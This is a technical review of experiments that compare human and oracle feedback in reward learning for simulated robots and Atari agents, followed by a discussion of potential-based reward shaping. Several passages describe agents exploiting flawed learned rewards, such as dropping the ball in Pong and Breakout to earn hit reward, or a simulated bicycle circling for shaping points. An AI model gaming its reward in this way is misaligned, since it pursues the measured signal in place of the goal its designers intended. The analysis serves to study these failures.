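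Rating segments took about twice as many queries as rating whole rollouts, mainly because of the start-up phase. The program needed eight initial ratings for whole rollouts but 32 for segments, eight for each stretch. After that, the oracle gave 12.5 ratings per run for whole rollouts and 8.4 for segments. Only one of the four stretches contained the via-point, and the program had no advance information about which one, so 24 of the initial 32 segment ratings concerned parts of the movement that didn't matter.

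The features also limited what a person could teach. The arm learned to approach the via-point from above. Olsthoorn would have found an approach from below more elegant, but could not teach it through ratings because the features were average positions, which contain too little information about the shape of the path.

### Did the human really do better?

Olsthoorn concludes that a human can outperform the oracle on simple tasks, and attributes this to the human's grades rising more steeply near the target. However, the results are too uncertain to show that the human did better.

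With whole rollouts, the human's result of 0.9 cm is only half a standard deviation below the oracle's average of 1.5 cm. If the oracle's results followed a bell curve, about 31% of its runs would be at least that good. The true share is probably higher, because a miss cannot be smaller than zero and a few bad runs can pull up the average. With segments, the human's result is 0.78 standard deviations below the oracle's average, and about 22% of the oracle's runs would be at least that good under the same assumption.

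A single run is also weak evidence of how well the human would do on average. If human-rated runs vary as much as oracle-rated ones, a result of 0.9 cm is consistent with a human average of up to about 3 cm.

There were other differences between the conditions:

- Olsthoorn raised the threshold for asking the human, expecting human ratings to be noisier. At the old threshold, the number of queries would have increased significantly. The similar query counts in the table therefore partly reflect this adjustment.
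- The rating window displayed the via-point and the rollouts that Olsthoorn had already graded. This made it easier to give consistent grades. The oracle drew its errors at random and made no use of earlier grades.
- The window also displayed the average position in each stretch, which is what the reward model used. Olsthoorn had designed the model and knew why these averages mattered.

The rater in this test was also trying to teach the goal the experiment measured, so the results don't show how well the method would work for an owner with other preferences.

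### Two goals and one grade

Olsthoorn then added a second goal. After crossing the via-point, the tip had to follow a straight line during the last quarter of the movement. The oracle combined the two errors using weights that the experimenter chose.

In the first version of this task, the reward model used the same average positions as before. In the second, it also used the variance of the position in each stretch, so that it could distinguish a steady path from a wavering one. Each table cell gives the result without the variances, then with them. The line error is the sum of squared deviations, in thousandths of a square metre.

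| Feedback | Miss of via-point (cm) | Line error | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle rates whole rollouts | 4.18 → 2.79 | 4.9 → 1.7 | 45 → 50 |
| Oracle rates segments | 2.00 → 2.35 | 8.3 → 1.0 | 52 → 54 |
| Human rates whole rollouts | 0.62 → 0.13 | 2.8 → 36.9 | 41 → 37 |
| Human rates segments | 1.7 → 1.67 | 5.6 → 10.0 | 38 → 59 |

Without the extra features, both human-rated runs beat the oracle's averages on both goals. But Olsthoorn says these two trials went "exceptionally well" and others did not, so comparing these two with the oracle's average favours the human.

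Olsthoorn also explains that luck played a part. Sometimes the program happened to show a rollout that met a goal very accurately. The rater could then grade it much higher than any earlier one, and the policy quickly moved towards it.

The extra features greatly reduced the line error when the oracle gave the ratings, but the error rose in both runs when Olsthoorn gave them. With whole rollouts, the arm came closer to the via-point than before and needed slightly fewer ratings, but its line error increased thirteenfold. These results are more mixed than the general decline in performance that the thesis describes.

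Chance is a less convincing explanation for the human's worse result on the line than for the human's better result on the via-point, although there was only one human run of each kind. With the extra features, the oracle's line error averaged 1.7 (standard deviation 1.6) for whole rollouts and 1.0 (standard deviation 1.5) for segments. The human's errors were 36.9 and 10.0, far outside that range.

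One reason is that each rollout's single grade has to cover both goals. If one rollout crosses the via-point precisely but strays from the line, and another does the opposite, the rater must decide how much each error matters and apply the same trade-off every time. An oracle does this automatically because its weights are fixed. Reward learning was meant to spare the engineer from choosing these weights, but here the rater had to express them through grades.

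The new features also called for ratings that seemed wrong to a person. Suppose one path runs perfectly straight but 3 cm above the line, while another is also 3 cm too high on average but wavers around that level with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The sum of squared deviations can be split into two parts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}(x_t-x_{\text{line}})^2 = N\left[(\text{average offset})^2 + \text{variance}\right].$$

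Per time step, the straight path has an error of 9 cm² and the wavering one has an error of 9 + 4 = 13 cm². The oracle therefore rates the straight path higher for being steady, even though it is in the wrong place. Olsthoorn found it counterintuitive to reward such a path. The average and the variance together determine this part of the oracle's score, which explains why adding the variance helped so much when the ratings came from the oracle.

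The display may have contributed to the problem. The rater saw graphs of the tip's position instead of a moving robot, and Olsthoorn thought there were now too many features to judge this way. He suggested adding plots of the variance.

Rating segments lets a person concentrate on one goal at a time. With a single goal, the rater could use any scale, but here the program adds up the rewards of the four segments, so the scales need to be comparable. If the rater grades the via-point from 1 to 100 and the line from 1 to 5, going from the worst line to the best adds only 4 points, and the arm learns almost nothing about the line.

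The program also tended not to ask about segments with low ratings, even when the rater thought they needed the most work. In the human-rated run with segments and extra features, most queries were about the segment with the via-point. Olsthoorn proposed showing some segments at random or letting the rater choose which ones to grade.

### Tests with other raters

Later work from Darmstadt, where Daniel and colleagues had developed their method, did not settle the question. In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a follow-up submitted to a 2018 robotics conference, Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues replaced ratings with comparisons, which they considered more reliable. They generated all the feedback from formulas with Gaussian noise rather than collecting it from people.

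One of Pinsler and colleagues' tasks was grasping, which Daniel and colleagues had chosen because it had no reliable measure of success. Pinsler and colleagues could write a formula for success because they worked in simulation, where they could measure the object's change in orientation and count its contacts with the hand. They called for larger experiments with human teachers because human errors might not be Gaussian.

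Experiments with human raters are still not routine. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

Kharyal and colleagues recruited eight people to test R4, their method for learning from ratings. Seven rated Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, and six rated Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each person gave 100 ratings per task and could choose how many grades to use.

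R4 uses only the order of the grades, so a rater's grades don't have to be evenly spaced. At each training step, it takes one trajectory from every grade, ranks these trajectories by predicted reward and compares the ranks with the grades. Suppose three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is the average squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67, and training adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce it.

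For each participant, Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models and then trained a separate policy on each. They found only a small difference in performance between policies based on human ratings and those based on simulated ratings. Participants found the work fairly easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is better evidence than the earlier tests because several people gave ratings and every reward model had its own training run. The result also depends on the learning method. When both used the same human ratings, R4 learned faster and reached higher rewards than the method from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, which sets fixed boundaries between grades and pulls all trajectories with the same grade towards the same predicted reward.

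However, the setting was easier than in the earlier studies. Participants rated a fixed collection of segments, so the program did not have to choose what to show them while the robot was still learning. Each person also gave far more ratings than Daniel and colleagues needed for grasping. The result therefore doesn't show that an untrained person could teach a robot with a few dozen ratings.

The participants' ratings were quite different from the simulated ones. People used between 4 and 12 grades, and some gave a grade to only one segment. R4 then used that segment every time it needed an example of that grade, so a single careless rating could have a large effect.

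The human raters also often gave different grades to segments with similar true rewards. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people have preferences the true reward does not capture. It could also mean that the raters graded inconsistently, and one rating per segment is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

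## Do human comparisons teach as well as an oracle's comparisons?

On most tasks, human comparisons have taught simulated robots and game-playing agents about as well as an oracle's comparisons, or somewhat less well. The evidence comes mainly from Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and a follow-up on Atari games a year later. In an earlier experiment with Pac-Man, people taught better than an oracle, but the people judged single moves, and the oracle had a flaw that an oracle for comparisons doesn't share.

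### 700 human labels on simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used eight tasks with simulated robots. For each task, they trained a policy using 700 human comparisons and others using 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle comparisons. They also trained policies directly on the true reward.

Comparing the human labels with the three amounts of oracle feedback shows how efficient the human labels were. If a robot learns about as fast from 700 human labels as from 350 oracle labels, the human labels are half as efficient. By this measure, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a walking robot called Ant, which learned clearly better from human labels, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright.

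The tasks left little room for human and oracle labels to differ in final performance. With 700 labels, the robots performed nearly as well on all eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 oracle labels they performed slightly better. A weaker source of labels would therefore mainly slow learning.

Christiano and colleagues also gave the contractors written criteria for each task, so they didn't have to work out the goal themselves. For the one-legged Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and height decided near-ties. For the Reacher arm, a clip in which the tip was near the target and then far from it ranked below one in which it stayed at a medium distance. The experiment thus measured how well people apply someone else's criterion to short clips, whereas an owner who teaches a robot also has to supply the criterion.

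The standard versions of these tasks deduct points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people cannot see torque in a video, and the oracle would have used information that the contractors lacked. The results therefore apply only to goals that are visible on a screen. Someone who wants a real robot to use less power or put less wear on its motors would have trouble judging either from a clip.

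### 5,500 human labels on Atari

On most of seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels, or 3,300, which makes a human label worth about 0.6 of an oracle label. (The paper's text gives the oracle's label counts for Atari as 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots. This is probably a copying error, because the same passage discusses results with 3,300 oracle labels.)

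There were exceptions in both directions. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent did better with human labels than with the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

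Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors may explain why human labels were often less useful than the oracle's. Several contractors also labelled the same run, and they may have applied different standards. They worked at uneven rates too, so many labels could come from the same stage of training.

Labeling at an uneven rate can harm learning even if every answer is correct. The planned schedule concentrates labels early in training, when the policy is changing fastest. After 500 initial comparisons, the rate falls so that about half of the remaining labels arrive in the first quarter of the run. The Atari learner keeps only the latest 3,000 labels. If a contractor answers 1,500 queries in one sitting of one to two hours, half of the stored labels come from a small part of a training run that lasts about a day. On Hopper, progress was irregular after one contractor departed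 from the schedule.

The experiment cannot separate these causes. Running an oracle that answered only when the contractors were at work would show how much of the gap is due to timing, but Christiano and colleagues report no such run.

### How much can one human run show?

Each human result comes from one run, while the oracle's results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Suppose that runs scatter around their average in a bell curve, that human-labelled runs scatter as much as oracle-labelled ones, and that $n$ oracle runs have a standard deviation of $s$. For chance to become an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level, the human run must differ from the oracle's average by more than

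$$t \, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}},$$

where $t$ corrects for estimating $s$ from only a few runs. It is 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three. The human run therefore has to be about 3 standard deviations away from the oracle's average on a robot task and about 5 on an Atari game. If five oracle runs averaged 2,000 points with a standard deviation of 300, a human run anywhere between about 1,090 and 2,910 would be unremarkable.

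A slight disadvantage on any one task could thus easily be due to chance. The pattern across tasks is better evidence, because if human and oracle comparisons were equally good, the human run should come out ahead about as often as behind. Christiano and colleagues mostly found it level or behind.

One of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about outside raters, as are the ratings by Daniel and Olsthoorn.

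### Atari again, with demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the human-oracle comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm. Their agent first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from comparisons. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning provided 6,800 labels in some experiments and 3,400 in others, and an oracle provided the same numbers.

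Human labels did better than the oracle's only on Beamrider, a shooting game. They did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about equally well on the other five games. Qbert was one of those five, so human labels do not always fail on it, though the agent now also had demonstrations to learn from, which helped greatly on Qbert.

Ibarz and colleagues went further than the 2017 study in explaining the gap. They observed that people answered 5% to 10% of comparisons incorrectly, then made the oracle give wrong answers at various rates to measure the harm. Errors at the human rate had only a minor effect on most games, but they did considerable damage on Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and each informative label matters more. Like the 2017 reward model, theirs allowed for 10% random answers. Half of those are right by chance, so this covers an error rate of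 only 5%, the lower end of the observed range.

The other cause was that people taught something different from the game score. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true one and found poor agreement on the same three games. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain learned reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which the game score does not penalize, and the agent became passive.

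The instructions may have encouraged this. The written criteria for Breakout in 2017 listed hitting the ball with the paddle as good play, along with breaking blocks and not losing the ball, but the game awards points only for breaking blocks. If the contractors in 2018 worked from similar criteria, they did roughly what the researchers had asked, and more careful labelling would not have closed the gap.

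The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant to help, but this produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating a fruitless behaviour.

On Qbert, human labels did not capture small differences, such as whether the agent had coloured one block or two within a clip. But over 1,000 steps, the learned reward agreed well with the score, which may be why human labels did about as well as the oracle's on this game.

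Three features of the design worked against the human labels:

- The oracle answered after every 100,000 steps of training. People answered about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, so their reward model was often out of date.
- For the analysis of the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took the oracle's most successful run, but they had only one human run to examine.
- Scores on Breakout vary widely, depending on whether the agent discovers how to tunnel behind the wall of blocks. Part of the human deficit on this game could be bad luck, although the poor agreement between learned and true reward is separate evidence of a problem.

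The choice of learning algorithm also had large effects. With oracle labels and no demonstrations, the 2018 algorithm scored 1,600 on Enduro and 3,000 on Beamrider, while the 2017 algorithm scored 0 and 10,000. The usefulness of human labels may also depend on the algorithm, so the two studies do not give a single ratio for how many human labels match one oracle label.

### Why people beat the oracle at Pac-Man

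Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, expected people to teach less well than an oracle but found that they taught better. Their raters watched Pac-Man make one move at a time and pressed a key for "correct action" or "bad action", or did nothing, rather than comparing clips. The agent learned with Advise, a method Griffith and colleagues had previously tested with a simulated teacher. It also received the game's own points, so the labels only helped it learn faster.

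The 26 volunteers and the oracle judged the same moves from the same videos. This comparison is therefore better controlled than those on Atari, where the labels affected the agent's behaviour and so which clips came up next. To build the oracle, Cederborg and colleagues trained a policy that always won. The oracle approved moves that matched the policy's choice and disapproved of the others. It gave no answer in situations that had not come up in the policy's training.

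Each volunteer first judged videos of two boards without any guidance about silence, then judged mirror images of the same videos. Before the second round, half of them learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had made no mistake, and the other half learned that silence would mean it could have done better. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games of learning.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
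|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance on silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| People, silence means could do better | 459 | 410 |

Without guidance on silence, human labels improved the score twice as much as the oracle's on board 2 and more than three times as much on board 3. The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat 30 training runs on the same person's labels as 30 independent observations. But even if all the variation came from differences between people, the average for 26 people would have a standard error of at most about 3 points on board 2 and 11 on board 3. The human lead was much larger than that, at 18 points on board 2 and 41 on board 3.

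The lead disappeared when people believed that silence meant approval. The oracle's labels also came from a single winning policy, and the experiment doesn't show how much the result would change with another one.

Cederborg and colleagues attribute the result to the oracle approving only the moves its own policy would make, when there are often several ways to win. If Pac-Man can safely go left or right around a wall and the oracle's policy goes left, the oracle labels a move to the right as bad. Advise assumed that 70% of labels were correct, so one such label would lower the estimated probability that the move is good from 50% to 30%. People could approve of both routes. The researchers found such errors when they checked the oracle's labels, though the labels were reliable where only one move would escape a ghost.

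Part of the human lead may also come from people approving moves more often, which requires no insight into alternative strategies. The videos showed games the researchers had played themselves, and their moves were better than random ones. Cederborg and colleagues found that the agent learned significantly better when every move was labeled good than when every move was labeled bad.

### Does the explanation hold elsewhere?

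A year later, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, including Cederborg, tested the explanation with oracles alone in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016). They point out that the Pac-Man experiment was not designed to verify this explanation. People might instead have steered the agent towards strategies that are easier to learn.

In the simplest test, an agent crosses a grid by one of two equally short routes, one of which runs past pits that end the game. Some oracles approved both routes and others only one. The agent learned more slowly when the oracle approved both, because it had more to explore. Its average reward became statistically indistinguishable from the optimum after 177 games with approval of both routes, and after 109 with approval of only the dangerous one. It learned fastest when the oracle approved only the safe route.

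The ranking changed with the task. On a large grid without pits, an oracle that approved every optimal move did slightly better than the others. On a large grid with pits, it was also among the best if the agent started each game in a random place, because the agent then had to know what to do everywhere. Pac-Man's ghosts choose a direction at random at junctions, which also puts the agent in varied situations. Cederborg and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible for Pac-Man, but Sahni and colleagues show that approving more moves is not better in general.

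This weakness affects oracles that copy a reference policy, including those that evaluate a robot's corrections by what a trained policy would have done. It does not affect the oracles that Christiano and Ibarz used. These add up the true reward in each clip, so two clips with the same total tie, whatever strategy the agent follows.

The studies also scored the result differently. Cederborg and colleagues scored the agent by game points, but their oracle judged moves by agreement with one policy, so people's feedback could train a higher-scoring agent than the oracle's. In the comparison experiments, the oracle's criterion was the same as the score, so people could only beat the oracle if their labels were easier to learn from.

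### Has the gap changed?

Recent studies don't show whether human labels now teach as well as an oracle's. Testing this would require training the same robot with equal numbers of labels from each source, given while it learns. Most experiments with people instead test whether a new method beats an old one. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers for 400 comparisons while a simulated arm learned to open a window. Their method, which uses comparisons to correct a rough hand-written reward, learned faster than PEBBLE. They report no run with an oracle on this task.

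PEBBLE struggled with the 400 human labels, but this may not be the volunteers' fault. In other tests by Cao and colleagues, its success rate fell below 60% when an oracle gave only about 500 labels in total, at 5 per round instead of 50. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward above the animation, as a "soft reference". An oracle would have used the same number, so their answers probably agreed with an oracle's more often than unaided judgements would have.

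Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also used people to check a new method, which starts by training reward models on examples of poor behaviour. They tested it with simulated teachers on nine tasks and report that it also succeeded in a study with 16 people. The small gap that Kharyal and colleagues found between human and simulated feedback was in ratings of stored clips, not comparisons during training.

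*PEBBLE* (2021) used an oracle for its measured results, while its authors acted as the human trainers for behaviours such as waving a leg. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on human preferences still uses an oracle because of the cost of human feedback, apart from some demonstrations of this kind. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to provide 5,000 labels for each of ten runs, as Cao and colleagues' oracle did, for one method on one task.

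Newer methods may have reduced the harm from human mistakes. Cao and colleagues tested MRN, a variant of PEBBLE, on a button-pressing task where the oracle gave 10% wrong answers, the upper end of the human range on Atari. MRN succeeded 16% of the time on its own and 99% of the time with a hand-written starting reward. At 15% wrong answers, the rates were 2% and 46%. However, in tests by Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE itself coped well with 10% wrong answers on a similar task without a hand-written starting reward. Using such a reward also means that someone still has to write part of the goal as a formula.

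## How does the shape of the feedback change what the robot learns?

Two raters can rank a robot's attempts in the same order and still teach it differently. Suppose three attempts miss by 1, 2 and 4 cm, and both raters prefer smaller misses. One takes off a point for each centimetre, while the other gives the closest attempt a 10 and the rest very little. Their feedback differs in shape, which is how steeply the score rises at each level of performance.

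The learning method determines whether this difference affects what the robot learns. R4, which Kharyal and colleagues tested with eight people, would treat both raters alike because it uses only the order of the grades, while Olsthoorn's arm would treat them differently.

### Three ways to grade the same four attempts

The policy update in Olsthoorn's study gives attempt $k$, with reward $R_k$, the weight

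$$w_k = \frac{\exp(10\,z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(10\,z_j)}, \qquad z_k = \frac{R_k - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the rescaled reward, which runs from 0 for the worst attempt in the batch to 1 for the best. The weights stay the same if every grade is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, but a nonlinear change to the grades alters them because it moves the attempts in between closer to the best one or further from it.

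Suppose four attempts miss the via-point by 1, 2, 4 and 8 cm. If the grade is minus the distance, the 2 cm attempt has a rescaled reward of 0.86 and the best attempt gets a weight of 0.80. If the grade is minus the square of the distance, the 8 cm attempt is so much worse that the other three look almost equally good. The 2 cm attempt's rescaled reward rises to 0.95, and the best attempt's weight falls to 0.58. If the grade is 10 divided by the distance, the grades are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The 2 cm attempt's rescaled reward is then only 0.43, and the best attempt gets a weight of 0.996.

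If all four attempts miss on the same side, and the miss changes in proportion to the policy's numbers, the new policy misses by the weighted average of the four distances. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for a rater who mistakes the 4 cm miss for 0.5 cm.

| Grade | Weight of best attempt | New miss (cm) | Weight of misjudged attempt | New miss after the error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
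| Minus distance squared | 0.58 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Minus distance | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| 10 ÷ distance | 0.996 | 1.0 | 0.995 | 4.0 |

Steep grades make the policy focus faster on the best attempt. In this batch, they gain 0.2 cm over linear grades if the rater judges correctly but lose 1.1 cm if the rater makes that one mistake.

A lucky attempt can cause similar trouble even when its grade is correct. An attempt with nearly all the weight passes on all of its random variations, even those unrelated to hitting the point, such as a detour. Averaging the attempts more evenly would partly cancel these variations. Olsthoorn's program also carries five earlier attempts, chosen by their reward, into each update, so an overrated attempt can affect several rounds. The reward model softens the effect because it blends each grade with the grades of similar attempts.

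The shape also determines which attempts an imperfect rater can tell apart. With linear grades, the step from 2 cm to 1 cm covers 14% of the range from worst to best grade, and the step from 8 cm to 4 cm covers 57%. With grades of 10 divided by distance, the two figures are swapped. If the rater's errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of the range, the rater will put the 1 cm and 2 cm attempts in the wrong order 16% of the time with linear grades, but almost never with 10 divided by distance. The reverse is true for the 4 cm and 8 cm attempts.

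Precise feedback near the target is therefore most useful late in training, when the arm already comes close. A fixed formula has the same shape throughout, but a person who chooses the scale can spread out the grades of poor early attempts and then give the first good one a much higher grade.

### Did steeper grades help Olsthoorn's arm?

Olsthoorn's ratings did differ in shape from the oracle's. Plots of the reward models learned from segment ratings show a peak at the via-point, which was much steeper with human ratings than with the oracle's, even allowing for the different scales. In the task with two goals, the reward was also steeper around both the point and the line. Olsthoorn attributes the human's better result with one target to this steepness, but that result may be due to chance.

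It isn't clear how steep the oracle's own grades were, because the thesis calls its reward function quadratic but gives a linear formula for the via-point (minus the distance). In the example with four attempts, the choice between the two changes the weight between 0.58 and 0.80, so a rater with steep grades would have a bigger advantage over a quadratic oracle than over a linear one.

Either way, the arm missed by less than a millimetre when it learned directly from the programmed reward, so the policy update didn't need a steeper reward to find the point. If steepness helped, it probably helped the reward model, by making near misses easier to tell apart when it had only a few inexact grades to learn from.

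Olsthoorn did not run the obvious check, which was to test a steeper oracle. Its grade could have been, for example, 10 divided by the sum of the distance and half a centimetre (the half centimetre keeps the grade finite at a perfect hit). If twenty runs with this oracle, and errors of the same relative size as before, had come as close to the target as the human-rated runs, steepness would be a good explanation, and the advantage would not require a person. Olsthoorn concedes that programming could produce similar reward functions, but expects this to take a lot of tuning.

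### Credit for progress in Enduro and Ant

Stretching or compressing parts of a rating scale keeps the attempts in the same order. People may also give credit for things that the true reward leaves out, which can change the order. When this extra reward guides the learner towards a goal, for example by rewarding progress along the way, researchers call it shaping.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the advantage of human feedback in the racing game Enduro to rewards for partial progress. Their learning algorithm explored by acting at random and rarely passed another car, so the score gave it little to learn from. The oracle had the same problem, because it rated two clips as tied whenever both had a reward of zero. The contractors had been told only to favour passing cars and not being passed, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing, so the agent got useful feedback before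 it could pass reliably.

Even so, the agent performed only comparably to DQN, a different algorithm that learns from the score. The contractors' feedback seems to have made up for poor exploration, and a better learner may explore well enough without it. In the 2018 experiments, which used another algorithm, human labels no longer gave better results than the oracle's on this game.

On Ant, the extra credit came from the researchers, who told the contractors to make standing upright the first priority. If neither robot was upright, the contractors were to favour the one whose centre was higher. Speed to the right broke ties only when both robots were upright or both had fallen.

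The true reward for Ant also contained a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found this simple bonus less useful, possibly because an oracle adds it to the reward for speed, so a robot can make up for not being upright by moving faster. If being upright is worth 1 point per second and each metre covered is worth 1 point, a robot that moves on its back at 2 metres per second earns more than one that walks upright at half a metre per second, but a contractor who followed the instructions would always choose the upright robot.

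An oracle could follow the same rule, since a simulator tracks the robot's height and orientation. Comparing that oracle with the contractors would show whether people contributed anything beyond the rule. Christiano and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their Ant result comes from one human run. The result is therefore better evidence that the criterion was good than that human judgement helped.

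Reward learning can produce shaping even without a person. Simulated robots learned slightly better from 1,400 oracle comparisons than from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this happened because the reward model had learned to reward any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. This is plausible because each comparison identifies the better clip but not the moment that made it better, so the model can also reward the movements leading up to a success.

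### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Extra reward for progress can also lead a robot away from its goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which additions avoid this problem. In lecture slides of the same title, Klassen (2016) uses a bicycle as an example. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. With no time limit, repeating these trips earns more than reaching the goal.

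Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The remedy is to give each position a number, called its potential, and to reward changes in potential. If the positions on the way to the goal have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, but a move back now costs 4. A round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. In general, the added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must have the form

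$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over $T$ steps, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the task goes on. Only the starting potential remains, and it is the same for every policy. The best policy therefore stays the best, and Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

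Single moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping reward, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses because some descriptions of the theorem deny it. But the theorem does rule out raising the total by looping. If a task has an end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Otherwise the leftover term depends on where the attempt finished, and the robot may choose where to finish based on the bonus.

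Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates. If an added reward doesn't have this form, then for some environment and some original reward, none of the policies that are best with the addition are best without it. Such an addition can still be harmless in a particular task.

### Why human feedback need not meet the condition

Christiano and colleagues replace the true reward with one learned from human feedback, rather than adding the feedback to the true reward. The theorem still applies if we treat the difference between the two rewards as the addition. To guarantee the same optimal policy, this difference would have to be a change in potential, apart from a change of scale or a constant, and nothing in how people give feedback ensures this.

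People may, for example, reward a state for as long as it lasts. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of legged robots, contrasts direct shaping, which adds the value of $\Phi$ to the reward at every step, with the potential-based form, which rewards increases in $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ is 1 when the robot is upright and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, a robot that gets up and then stands for 100 steps gets 100 points from direct shaping but only 1 from the potential-based form. The preference for an upright Ant resembles direct shaping. It probably did no harm because an Ant that runs well is also upright, but a stronger preference could teach a robot to stand still.

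Rewarding progress is safe only if a setback takes away as much reward as the progress earned. A contractor who watches 1.7-second clips can't check whether the two balance, and the Atari instructions told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. Comparisons can teach the model that falling back is worse than catching up, but not that the two must cancel exactly. In the 2018 experiments, the agent could collect the reward for hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout by dropping the ball, which created a loop much like the bicycle's.

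When a person praises actions, the potential can depend on the action as well as the state. Shaping then no longer shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the learner must add the potential back when it chooses an action, or it may choose wrongly.

Researchers have also tried to convert arbitrary advice into a form that does not alter the best policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a conversion method in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it can alter the best policy. They proposed reducing the advice during training until only the original reward is left. This could work for an agent like the one in the Pac-Man experiments, which received the game's points as well as human labels. It does not help a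 robot that learns its whole reward function from a person, because the robot has nothing to learn from once the person's feedback is gone.

Shaping that preserves the best policy doesn't necessarily speed up learning. Klassen explains that the best potential for a state would be the highest total reward the learner can still earn from there, since this makes learning easy. A person who sees that a car in Enduro is about to pass another one is making a rough estimate of this kind (people may also judge clips by regret, which likewise depends on what the robot could have achieved). *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) puts a language model's feedback into potential-based form, which preserves the best policy, but warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering the learner away from the useful parts of the task. It is not yet known whether the language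 model's feedback speeds up learning, because the pilot experiment ran without the shaping.

### How much of the shape do comparisons keep?

When raters compare attempts, the most they can do for an exceptionally good one is choose it every time. They can't give it an exceptionally high grade, so comparisons lose much of the information that ratings could convey about how good each attempt is.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a learner can't distinguish two reward functions that rank all trajectories in the same order, even with infinitely many comparisons of whole trajectories from an error-free oracle. They then ask whether this ambiguity matters for the intended use. It doesn't if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy.

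Knowing the order of the trajectories' total rewards is enough if the robot fully controls the outcome, because it only has to find the best trajectory. If chance is involved, the differences between the totals also matter. Suppose a safe route has a true total of 2, while a shortcut has an equal chance of 0 or 3. The shortcut averages 1.5, so the safe route is better. A reward model that assigns these outcomes totals of 0, 2 and 10 has the right order, but it values the shortcut at 5 on average, so the robot takes the shortcut.

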